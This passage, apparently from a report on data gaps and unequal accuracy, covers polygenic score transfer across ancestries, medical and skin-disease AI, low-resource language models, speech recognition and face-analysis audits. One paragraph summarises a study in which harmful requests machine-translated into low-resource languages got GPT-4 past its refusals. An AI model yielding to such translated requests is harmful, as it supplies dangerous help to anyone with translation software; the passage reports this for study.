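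A single active variant with one tag is enough to show the size of the problem. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlation between tag and active variant in the training population and in a second one, and let p₁ and p₂ be the active variant's frequencies. If the variant has the same effect in both populations and the trait varies equally in both, the second population keeps this share of the accuracy:

(r₂² ÷ r₁²) × (p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ p₁(1 − p₁)).

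With correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 and frequencies of 30% and 10%, the result is 0.31 × 0.43, or about 13%. The biology in this example is the same in both populations.

Differences in variant frequency usually favour the population that was studied first. A GWAS detects common variants most easily, so a European study tends to pick out variants that are more common in Europeans than elsewhere (Saunders, Vrieze and Liu, 2026, *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*). People of African ancestry are at a particular disadvantage. *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues, 2026) reports that African genomes contain about a million more variants on average than other genomes, and that the correlations between neighbouring variants are weaker.

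### Who takes part in the studies

People of European ancestry made up 90.53% of all participants in genome-wide association studies (GWAS) in mid-2025, according to GWAS Diversity Monitor figures reported by Pomales-Matos and colleagues. An undated page from the University of Oxford, whose researchers run the monitor, gives the share as 89.31% in March 2020 and 95.67% at some later date. The monitor counts a person again each time another study uses their genome, so a burst of new analyses of UK Biobank could change the share without any new volunteers. The share is therefore a fair guide to which data researchers use, but a poor one to how many different people have given DNA.

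Ancestry imbalance is worse in some fields than in others. In major psychiatric GWAS over the past five years, 85% of samples came from people of European ancestry in rich countries, and for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder the figure was almost 100%, according to *A comprehensive overview of the biological foundations of ADHD*. *Immigration and Mechanisms of Selection Bias in Electronic Health Record-Linked Genomics Research* finds that in heart disease research, the median number of ancestry categories per study nearly tripled in four years, as researchers turned to databases that link DNA to hospital records. But a study can add a category with a few hundred people in it, so we can infer little from this increase about each group's share of the samples.

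### How much accuracy survives

Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025) made the broadest recent measurement in *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*. They built scores for about 50 traits (52 in the abstract, 54 in the body), from blood pressure and cholesterol to schooling, smoking and life satisfaction. Each score used about 2.9 million variants, with weights from European GWAS that excluded the test participants. Those participants came from UK Biobank and the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans over 50. For each trait, they measured how much of the variation the score explained after accounting for age, sex and broad ancestry, then divided each group's result by the result among Europeans. A value of 50% means that the score explains half as much of the variation as it does among Europeans.

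They also worked out how much accuracy each score ought to keep if only correlations and frequencies differed between the groups. This is the calculation above, extended to many variants at once. The share of the loss that these two causes explain is

(1 − predicted accuracy kept) ÷ (1 − observed accuracy kept).

| Ancestry group in UK Biobank | People tested | Accuracy kept | Predicted from correlations and frequencies alone | Share of the loss explained |
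|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 11,413 | 54% | 87% | 25% |
| East Asian | 2,216 | 31% | 79% | 34% |
| African | 9,494 | 28% | 36% | 82% |

The accuracy figures here are averages over 47 traits from the paper's results section, which also supplies standard errors of about three to six points. The abstract has 51%, 37% and 24%. The choice matters for one comparison: in the abstract the East Asian group is clearly better served than the African group, and in the results the two are too close to separate. The shares in the last column are the abstract's, and the results section differs from them by less than two points. (Putting the table's averages into the formula gives 28%, 30% and 89%, because Alemu and colleagues computed the share trait by trait and only where the loss was statistically clear.)

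The earlier benchmark is Martin and colleagues' *Clinical use of current polygenic risk scores may exacerbate health disparities* (2019), which covered 17 mostly physical traits in UK Biobank. Scores kept about 63% of their accuracy in the South Asian group, 50% in the East Asian group and 22% in the African group. The African figure is nearly the same in the newer work, but the Asian figures are lower there. That work includes far more behavioural traits, and scores for those traits transfer worst. For cognition and education, Alemu and colleagues found that the African group kept 12% of the accuracy and the East Asian group 15%, compared with 36% and 62% for measurements such as cholesterol and blood pressure.

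Saunders and colleagues found even steeper losses for smoking and drinking. They tested scores based on European data on 217,812 Americans and found that the scores kept 3.8% of their accuracy in people of African ancestry, 22.5% in people of East Asian ancestry, and 36.0% in a Latin American ancestry group. Part of the problem was the limited data available to build better scores. The GWAS of who takes up smoking had 2,669,029 European participants and 119,589 of African ancestry, a ratio of 22 to one.

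The boundaries between these groups are partly arbitrary, and accuracy also declines within each group. When Saunders and colleagues sorted Americans of European ancestry by genetic distance from the people in the original GWAS, the smoking score explained 12.7% of the variation among the nearest tenth and 8.7% among the furthest tenth.

### What the unexplained part means

Correlations and frequencies leave about three-quarters of the South Asian loss and two-thirds of the East Asian loss unexplained. Differences in how genes work across populations could produce the remainder, but so could several other things.

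Environment is the most obvious factor. A variant that raises the appetite for cigarettes has little effect where few people smoke. In the full version of the formula, such a difference in environment lowers either the correlation between a variant's effects in the two populations or the trait's heritability, which is the share of its variation associated with genetic differences. Alemu and colleagues tried to add heritability to the calculation, but the non-European samples were too small to estimate it for most traits. They could estimate it for height in the African group, and including it raised the explained share to nearly 100%.

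Some of the loss may come from flaws in the European scores. An ordinary GWAS compares people from different families, so its weights can reflect differences in upbringing or region that happen to correlate with certain variants. Family-based studies avoid this, because chance decides which of a parent's two versions of a gene each child inherits. When Alemu and colleagues switched to family-based weights for body mass index, the share of accuracy retained in the African group rose from 5% to 34%. This was the only improvement that remained significant after they corrected for testing many traits, and most family-based scores had no measurable accuracy in that group, since the underlying studies are small. The body mass index result does show that a score can lose accuracy in other groups because some of its accuracy among Europeans never came from the person's own genes.

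The calculation also has its own errors. Nobody knows which variants are active, so researchers treat any close, well-correlated neighbour as a candidate. For several cholesterol measures in the African group, the method "explained" well over 100% of the loss. Saunders and colleagues applied the same formula to different traits, chose variants differently, and attributed 67% of the East Asian loss to correlations and frequencies, about twice the share in the table. The African figure varies less between the two studies, at 84% in theirs and 82% in Alemu and colleagues'.

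Saunders and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't depend on the formula. In regions of the genome where parents' DNA is rarely reshuffled, correlations between neighbouring genetic variants are similar across populations. If differences in these correlations were the whole problem, scores built from those regions should transfer well. They did transfer better than scores from heavily reshuffled regions, but even in the least reshuffled quarter of the genome, accuracy for people of African ancestry was only 2.7% of the accuracy for Europeans.

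### Whether more participants would close the gap

How much additional participants would help depends on who they are. Adding more Europeans would make the existing weights more precise, but most of those weights would still be assigned to tag variants chosen for Europeans. Adding more people from the badly served group would address most of the known causes of poor prediction at once. Researchers would be able to choose tag variants that work in that group, find the variants that are common there, and estimate effects under the conditions in which its members live.

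Genetic prediction of drinking shows how useful a group's own data can be. The GWAS of weekly drinks had 160,775 East Asian participants and 2,428,851 Europeans. The score built from the East Asian data predicted drinking in East Asians far better than any other drinking score that Saunders and colleagues tested did in any group. Most of its advantage came from one variant in *ALDH2*, a gene involved in breaking down alcohol. The variant is common in East Asia and extremely rare elsewhere, so adding more Europeans would not have made it useful for prediction.

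If genetic differences account for less of a trait's variation in one population, even a perfect score will explain less there, and adding participants won't change that. In the formula for group error, that part of the gap belongs to δ, the error that remains however much data there is. Alemu and colleagues used only variants carried by at least 1% of the relevant chromosomes in each group, and finding rarer variants requires fuller sequencing of each person.

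Statistical methods can make better use of existing data. PRS-CSx combines GWAS results from several populations, accounts for the correlations between variants in each, and lets a variant's effect differ between them. PolyPred tries to identify which variant in a region of the genome affects the trait and gives that variant more weight. *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* (Momin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on five traits, training on up to 258,792 white British people and testing on other Europeans, South Asians and Africans. PRS-CSx and an older method were best for height and body mass index, which depend on very many variants. PolyPred and a simple threshold method were best for cholesterol, where fewer genes have larger effects. Since no method was best for every trait, a developer needs test data from the target group to choose one.

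A simpler approach keeps the score unchanged and adds measures of each person's ancestry to the prediction. Wang, Sofer and colleagues found that this raised the share of height variation explained by about five percentage points among 11,856 Latinos in the United States, compared with about one point among white British people. However, ancestry measures can reflect average differences in childhood diet between groups as easily as genetic differences.

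Even multi-ancestry scores rest on very uneven data. *A multi-ancestry polygenic risk score for body mass index* draws on data from up to 1.67 million people of European ancestry and 140,000 of African ancestry. About 85% of the latter are American veterans, so very little of the data comes from Africa. In a study of congenital heart disease described by Pomales-Matos and colleagues, a score built from the most diverse data available was still far weaker in people of African ancestry. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with 16% higher odds of disease in that group, compared with 65% in people of European ancestry.

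### All of Us, and the genomes anyone can download

The largest attempt to collect the missing data is All of Us, a research programme of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. The 217,812 people in the smoking and drinking study were All of Us participants. The programme's June 2026 release has data on more than 747,000 participants, including 535,000 whole genomes, and NIH (2026) calls the database the world's largest to combine genomes with health records.

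NIH says that 86% of participants come from groups "historically underrepresented in biomedical research", a wide definition that includes women, older adults, people with disabilities, people in rural areas, and racial and ethnic minorities. The sample that Saunders and colleagues drew from an earlier release gives a better idea of ancestry. Among people whom the programme placed in one of four ancestry categories, 57% were European, 22% African, 18% Latin American and 2.5% East Asian. This is far more balanced than the GWAS total, but the 48,616 people of African ancestry are still few compared with the millions in the European studies.

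The programme is now shrinking. NIH's *Funding and Research Partnerships* projects $122 million in annual appropriations for the 2027 fiscal year, nearly 80% below the 2023 level, because a ten-year fund that Congress created in 2016 has run out. The fund contributed only $31 million in 2026, its last year, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, so most of the fall came earlier. Other parts of NIH and two other federal agencies contributed about $106 million in 2026 for studies that particularly interest them. NIH says that the cuts have reduced enrolment, scaled back data collection and delayed a planned cohort of children. Existing participants' data remain available, so the people left out are those who had not yet joined.

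Researchers must register to use All of Us. *The Subtle Crisis* (LoTempio, 2026) covers the much smaller set of genomes that anyone may download and use for any purpose. Laboratories have sequenced tens of millions of genomes, but fewer than 5,000 are available on these terms. About 3,200 of them come from the 1000 Genomes Project, which recruited from 26 populations, and about 1,100 come from volunteers in the United States and Britain. Most of the standard human reference sequence comes from one anonymous donor.

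LoTempio criticizes how projects chose these people as well as how many they chose. A project that recruits from a list of named populations gets a separate cluster for each one, with gaps between them, and the clusters are easy to mistake for natural categories. A patient whose ancestry falls in a gap gets compared with the nearest named group. Adding more people from the same list would not fill the gaps.

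The argument has limited force for polygenic scores, as LoTempio partly concedes, because association studies use far larger private and restricted collections. It still applies indirectly, since Alemu and colleagues used the 1000 Genomes data to assign people to ancestry groups, and they warn that the European bias of such reference panels may distort their estimates of correlations and frequencies. The argument is stronger for AI models in genomics. If most of the useful data are private, the companies that hold them will build the strongest models, and outsiders won't be able to check whose genomes were used, as they can with a model trained on public data.

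Gaps in the reference data show most clearly in genetic diagnosis. When a laboratory finds an unusual variant in a patient, it checks how often healthy people carry it. If the variant is common in a population that nobody sampled, it looks rare and therefore suspicious. In tests for inherited heart-muscle disease that Pomales-Matos and colleagues cite, 39.8% of patients from under-represented minorities got an inconclusive result, against 24.6% of White patients. The tests also found a disease-causing variant in a smaller share of minority patients, 18.4% against 29.0%. That second gap is harder to interpret, because the disease may more often have other causes in some groups.

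### Where the patients in medical AI live

Developers train medical AI more often on scans, photographs and hospital files than on DNA, and they mostly get this data from hospitals they already work with. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Geographic Distribution of US Cohorts Used to Train Deep Learning Algorithms*, traced the patients behind 56 American studies of image-reading software. In 40 of the studies, at least some patients came from California, Massachusetts or New York. Thirty-four states supplied no patients.

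The data are similarly concentrated worldwide. *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (2022) reviewed clinical AI papers from 2019 and found that 41% of the databases came from the United States and 14% from China. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, checked the documents for 692 devices that the US regulator had allowed on the market and found that only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of the test patients.

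A map of training hospitals is only indirect evidence of unequal accuracy. Patients at a New York hospital may be more varied than those of several absent states put together, and a broken wrist looks much the same in Boston and Boise. Geography matters more where disease rates, equipment or treatment habits differ, as with formulas that predict heart disease from ordinary clinical records. Pomales-Matos and colleagues note that QR4, a British formula, beats older British scores but has not been tested outside Britain, and that the developers of PREVENT, its American counterpart, validated it on American data. These results are weak evidence of how accurate either formula would be for patients in Lagos.

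The Pooled Cohort Equations, an older American formula for estimating the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, worked poorly for many Black Americans. For a third of Black adults, the estimated risk was less than 70% or more than 250% of the estimate for a White adult with the same risk factors. The newer PREVENT formula leaves race out and has done well in American tests.

### Skin disease

Software that diagnoses skin conditions learns from photographs, and most collections of these photographs show mainly pale skin. In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) assembled 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics, about a third of them of dark skin, all with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. They tested three existing programs that separate malignant from benign growths. The programs ranked a random malignant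 growth above a random benign one 64%, 61% and 72% of the time on light skin, and 55%, 50% and 57% of the time on dark skin. Guessing would give 50%. One program caught 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin.

All three systems did much worse on these photographs than on their original test sets, even for light skin, so the shortage of dark skin in their training data was only part of the problem. Uncommon diseases were another part. Further training on some of the new photographs closed the gap between skin tones, which suggests that the shortage was a cause of the gap and can be fixed. Faulty labels are a harder problem, because dermatologists who judged the photographs by eye were also less accurate on dark skin, and many training sets use such judgements in place of biopsies.

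Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) tested how software affects doctors' diagnoses in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. They showed photographs to 389 dermatologists and 459 general doctors. Without help, the dermatologists named the right disease 38% of the time and the general doctors 19%, and both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. Suggestions from a program that was about equally accurate across skin tones raised both groups' accuracy by more than a third. But the gap between skin tones grew among the general doctors, which shows that a program's equal accuracy across groups does not guarantee equal accuracy from the doctors who use it.

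### Who gets the products, and whether their health improves

All of Us has already returned more than 733,000 health-related DNA results to over 277,000 participants, according to NIH, and companies sell polygenic scores as part of disease-prevention services. Any benefit goes first to research participants and paying customers, and neither group is a random sample of the people at risk.

Almost all of this literature is about accuracy. Whether a score improves anyone's health also depends on what a doctor does with it, whether the patient can get follow-up care, and whether that care works. A less accurate score puts a group at a disadvantage only if acting on an accurate one would have helped. A group may even be better off without a score that leads to unnecessary biopsies. Trials can show whether a score improves health, but there are few. NIH mentions one still under way, which is testing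 a low-cost prostate cancer risk model in 5,000 American veterans. The skin software studies above tested diagnoses from photographs and did not affect any patient's treatment.

The best-documented health benefit from studying an under-represented group is a type of cholesterol drug. About 2% of African Americans carry variants that disable the gene *PCSK9*, compared with fewer than 0.1% of European Americans, and carriers have lower cholesterol and less heart disease. According to the ADHD review, that discovery led to alirocumab and evolocumab, which lower cholesterol by blocking the gene's protein. Patients don't need to carry the variants or share the carriers' ancestry to benefit.

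## Too little recorded material: language, speech and face recognition

A language model predicts which piece of text comes next. Any text can serve as labeled training data, because each word is the correct prediction for the words before it. Developers don't need doctors or assessors to label it, so how well a model handles a language depends heavily on how much digital text exists in that language. Researchers call a language low-resource when there is little digital text or speech to train on, however many people speak it.

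### Which languages have text

Hausa, with about 94 million speakers in Nigeria, counts as a low-resource language, while Finnish, with fewer than six million, counts as high-resource. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August, draws the same contrast between Catalan and Swedish on one side and Swahili and Zulu on the other, and attributes the difference to the volume of digitised text. English accounts for 42.6% of the web addresses in a February 2026 snapshot by Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of web pages supply much of the text used for training. Russian is second, with 6.2%.

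*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. Dividing the first by the second gives a rough measure of coverage per speaker.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
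| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

German has about 21 times as many web pages per speaker as Arabic. The Chinese figure may be low partly because much Chinese writing is in apps that outside crawlers can't access. Bengali would have fewer pages per speaker than Arabic. In *Structural Silence* (2026), Roy and Roy estimate that Bengali makes up less than 0.5% of web content, although nearly 4% of the world's population speaks it, and that models train on 67 English tokens (small pieces of text) for every Bengali token.

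Wealth and a history of official use and publishing each explain part of this pattern. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and data sets. Among languages with at least one model, a language with ten times as many speakers as another typically has only about twice as many models, and speaker numbers account for about 30% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). Breton, with some 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, which has 31 million speakers, mostly in Nigeria, while Nigerian Pidgin has ten models for about 85 million speakers.

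The languages with far more models than their speaker numbers predict are overwhelmingly European. They include several Saami languages of Finland, whose high model counts Occhini and colleagues link to the European Union's support for minority languages. They also include Latin and Ancient Greek, which have no native speakers but plenty of copyright-free text and interested scholars. The number of models declines fairly slowly down to about the 116th language in the ranking, then much faster. Nearly all the languages above that point are official languages of a state or an international body, with schools, ministries and publishers that routinely produce text.

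National wealth does little to help a language that the state doesn't use. In the United States and Australia, every language other than English is among those left behind. Wu Chinese, spoken in and around Shanghai, one of the richest parts of China, has about 80 million speakers but only ten models, presumably because most of its speakers write in Standard Chinese. Occhini and colleagues point out that a model count shows where developers put effort, not whether the models are any good, but the data sets on the same site have a similarly uneven distribution across languages.

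Some of the missing text exists on paper. In Massey University's *AI speaks English*, the computer scientist Surangika Ranathunga describes using character-recognition software to extract text from printed Sinhala and Tamil material that nobody had digitised. This helps languages with a printed literature, but not those that are mainly spoken rather than written.

### What scarcity costs the user

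Users of a low-resource language often pay more for the same message because the software that prepares text for a model, called a tokeniser, splits it into more pieces, called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or less than a single character. To build a tokeniser, developers commonly start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merge the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a sample. If the sample is mostly English, a word like "information" soon becomes one token, while words in a language that is rare in the sample stay in fragments. Scripts differ even before the first merge, since the standard encoding stores an English letter in one byte and a Bengali one in three.

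AI companies usually charge by the token. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens, and a message takes 100 tokens in English and 300 in another language. A million such messages cost $1,000 in English and $3,000 in the other language. The model also takes about three times as long to write them in that language, and the longest document it can handle is a third as long. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that the same text can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. The United Nations Development Programme's *Building Safer AI for All Languages* reports that use in other languages currently costs up to five times as much as equivalent use in English.

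UNDP also lists weaker safeguards among the problems. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests using examples mostly in a few major languages, and the model may not refuse the same requests in other languages. The best-known demonstration is Yong, Menghini and Bach's *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023). They used ordinary translation software to translate harmful English requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. For 79% of the requests, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to at least one translation, compared with less than 1% for the English originals. GPT-4 is long out of date, and so are these figures, but they show that a shortage of data in one language can endanger people who don't speak it, because anyone can use translation software to make requests in that language.

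The most familiar effect of too little recorded material is weaker answers. The World Bank reports that an earlier generation of models was, on average, about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French. The Bank's Arabic example points to a problem that a single benchmark score for "Arabic" would miss. Models learn mostly from formal written Arabic, which differs a good deal from what people speak in Cairo or Casablanca. When researchers replaced one key term in a formal sentence with its Egyptian equivalent, one leading model's accuracy fell from 94% to about 65%, and another's from 90% to about 55%.

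### How one language helps another

Models usually do better in a low-resource language than they would if they trained only on text in that language, because they train on many languages at once. Words that play the same role in different languages tend to get similar internal representations. Once a model can connect a Swahili word problem to those shared representations, it can apply arithmetic it learned almost entirely from English. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. In Rolf and colleagues' formula for group error, this effect belongs in the middle term, which shrinks as records from any group are added to the training set.

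Transfer works very well for school mathematics. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when the problems are in other languages. Google's Gemini-3-Flash lost 0.4 percentage points, while two much smaller Google models, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-1B, lost 13.4 and 24.7. Gemini-3-Flash solves over 99% of these problems, which leaves little room for a gap. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 90.4% in the other languages and also showed no measurable loss, so the easiness of the test doesn't fully explain the small losses.

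The small models' losses fit an older finding. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2020), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues kept a model's size fixed and raised the number of training languages from 7 to 100. Low-resource languages benefited at first from related languages with more data. But as more languages shared the model's limited capacity, average accuracy on a test of sentence meaning fell from 71.8% to 67.7%. Using a larger model reduces this effect.

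Transfer helps much less with things that only the language's own speakers write down, such as idiom, spelling, local facts and, above all, how to produce good sentences. Ranathunga gives the example of a model that wrote a mathematics problem with correct arithmetic, but in which somebody travels from Britain with a gift of Ceylon tea to Sri Lanka, where the tea comes from.

### Scores in 2026

*DeepSEA* (October 2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found only small losses for the strongest models. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored 99.2 on mathematics in English and 96.4 in low-resource languages. On science it scored 86.5 and 86.1, and its largest reported drop was from 87.9 to 81.7. The mathematics gap looks bigger when measured in mistakes, which rise from 8 to 36 per thousand questions.

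Models that anyone can download did much worse. The best closed models had translation error scores of 2.4 for high-resource languages and 3.5 for low-resource ones. Two small downloadable models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 14.8 and 17.6 for low-resource languages. Both are old, but small models are the ones that can run cheaply on local machines with a poor internet connection. People who speak low-resource languages may therefore be more likely to depend on the models that handle those languages worst.

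Even the best systems still vary in how well they translate into and out of the least recorded languages. In August, *M-GATE* (2026) published normalised scores for a set of difficult texts, with higher scores indicating better performance.

| Language | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 (high effort) | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Assamese | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Dzongkha (Bhutan) | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
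| Tigrinya (Ethiopia) | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Tagalog | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Fijian | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Quechua | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Maltese has roughly half a million speakers and Quechua several million, but Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which translates its laws into it. The gap in automatic scores between the two languages fell from 0.40 with GPT-5 to 0.24 with GPT-5.5, almost entirely because Quechua improved. Scores for Kinyarwanda and Tagalog didn't change. Comparing models within one language is safer than comparing languages, since an automatic score may penalize some grammars more than others.

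A model that answers single questions well may still fail at longer tasks. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. These agents used the email, calendar and other apps of a simulated phone. The researchers translated the tasks and all the phone's contents into ten languages and gave each agent three attempts. All seven agents did worse outside English, by 8.8 percentage points (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 18.4 (a small Qwen model). Larger models within one family did not close the gap, and more reasoning effort barely reduced it.

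Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of that gap to real failures by the agents, 35% to faulty translation of the tasks and 10% to errors by the automatic marker. If those shares held for every agent, the real gap would be about 5 to 10 points. Scarce data is not the only cause, because the ten languages included Chinese and Japanese, which have plenty of it. English marks whether a request concerns one email or several, but Chinese and Japanese often leave this to context, so agents sometimes acted on more items than the user meant.

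Most languages do not appear in these tables. Africa has around 2,000 languages, and Barker (2026) reports in *Africa's AI challenge* that research on six large language models found 98% of these languages unsupported. Developers acknowledge the unevenness in general terms. Anthropic states in its September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 that "output quality varies by language".

### Whether language support changes who uses AI

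In May 2025, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often, on average, as those in low-income countries, according to *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026). Language could be part of the reason, but so could lower incomes, less reliable electricity and fewer office jobs in poorer countries.

Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, tried to separate these causes with Microsoft's usage data from 147 countries and economies. They estimated that 9.9% of working-age people use AI in countries whose dominant language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. Adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age structure reduced the gap from 11.4 percentage points to 2.1, so most of it is associated with those factors. The remaining gap is still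 sizeable where only about 10% of people use AI, since it implies that use would be about a fifth higher without the language handicap.

The estimate is fragile. Its 95% interval runs from 4% to 38%, and two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that just include zero. After weighting for similarity, the comparison group provides only about as much information as 21 countries would. Misra and colleagues didn't adjust for education or digital skills, which probably differ between the two groups of countries in the same direction as language.

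The country classification is also crude. Kenya, Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo count as high-resource because of English and French, though many of their people are more comfortable in other languages. If poor language support holds back use there, counting these countries as high-resource makes the effect look smaller than it is. Indonesia counts as low-resource, even though Misra and colleagues list Indonesian as a mid-resource language.

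Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* reports lower adoption in Malawi and Laos than income and internet access would predict. In Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the share of South Koreans using AI rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 37.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft connects this growth to GPT-5, which was substantially better in Korean than earlier models. In Japan, use rose faster than the world average as the models' Japanese caught up with their English. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English on a test of general knowledge, while GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English on a harder version.

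These histories have no comparison group, and the same releases also added image generation and other attractive features. Japan and South Korea are also rich countries with good internet access, where language may have been the main remaining obstacle. Better performance in Hausa would reach fewer people in a place without electricity. Language probably has some effect, but the evidence doesn't show how large it is.

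Misra and colleagues conclude that the only solution is to build better data sets for low-resource languages. This is too strong for questions about mathematics or science, where models can use what they learned in other languages, but it is closer to the truth for writing good Quechua.

### Speech

Speech recognition brings back the cost of labels, because developers generally need recordings together with transcripts that somebody has typed. The standard measure of its accuracy is the word error rate:

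word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken.

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) gave the first clear measurement of a racial gap in accuracy. The study ran commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans, matching the clips by length and by the speakers' age and sex. The average error rate was 19% for white speakers, 35% for Black speakers and 41% for Black men. At least half the words were wrong in transcripts of 23% of the clips from Black speakers, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers.

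To find the cause, the researchers compared identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers. The error rate for Black speakers was still almost twice as high, so grammar and vocabulary can't be the main explanation. The systems were apparently worse at recognizing Black speakers' pronunciation, which suggests that the training data included too few recordings of African American speech. The white speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so region may account for some of the difference. But errors were most common for Black speakers who used the most features of African American English, as one would expect if the systems had been trained on little of it.

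A newer method reduces the need for transcripts by first training a model on large amounts of untranscribed audio, but it doesn't help if that audio contains little of a dialect. Chang, Chou and colleagues tested four such models in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024). All four made more errors on African American English than on mainstream American English, and errors again rose with the number of dialect features in a sentence.

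Speech recognition now covers far more languages. Caciolai and colleagues note that Meta's Omnilingual ASR recognises more than 1,600. On its release in 2025, Meta reported that the system got fewer than one character in ten wrong for 78% of them, which leaves roughly 350 languages with higher error rates. Counting languages reveals little about how well a system works for different speakers of each one. English was already the best-supported language when Koenecke and colleagues found that commercial systems got about a third of Black speakers' words wrong.

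### Faces

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether somebody is a man or a woman. The usual test collections contained few dark-skinned women, so they built a new one from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They used a dermatologists' scale to sort the faces into darker-skinned and lighter-skinned groups, and tested systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on them.

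Overall error rates were between 6% and 12%. Microsoft's system made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women. IBM's and Face++'s systems misclassified over 34% of darker-skinned women, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies and sent them the results. All three released new versions within seven months of the audit. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the percentage of faces each system misclassified, with the first audit's figure on the left of each arrow.

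| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 → 1.5 | 6.0 → 0.3 | 1.7 → 0.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 → 4.1 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 6.0 → 1.0 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| IBM | 34.7 → 17.0 | 12.0 → 0.6 | 7.1 → 2.4 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Amazon (second audit only) | 31.4 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 0.0 |
| Kairos (second audit only) | 22.5 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 0.0 |

Microsoft and Face++ removed most of their error on darker-skinned women and IBM removed about half, with almost no loss of accuracy for anybody else. Amazon and Kairos, which the earlier audit had not named, were still about as bad as the first three had been. This is good evidence that the publicity mattered, but not proof, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos earlier and they might have improved too. The companies also knew that the auditors used well-lit official portraits, and good results on those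 may not carry over to other pictures. The World Bank cites accuracy differences of as much as 50% between women from developing and developed countries.

The companies could close the gap quickly because the fix was cheap for firms of their size. Microsoft said it had added more varied faces to its training and test data and improved the classifier. Photographs of dark-skinned women are plentiful, unlike written Fijian, although some people object to having their photographs in face datasets at all. The error was also easy to explain and embarrassing to companies selling the technology to governments and large businesses. A language community without much money can't threaten a developer's sales in the same way.

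Guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising who the person is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests recognition algorithms, which compare two photographs and declare a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Its demographic study, published by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka in December 2019, covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. Rates of false matches varied far more between groups than rates of missed matches. Many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some groups as for others. In the international photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. They were also higher for women than for men.

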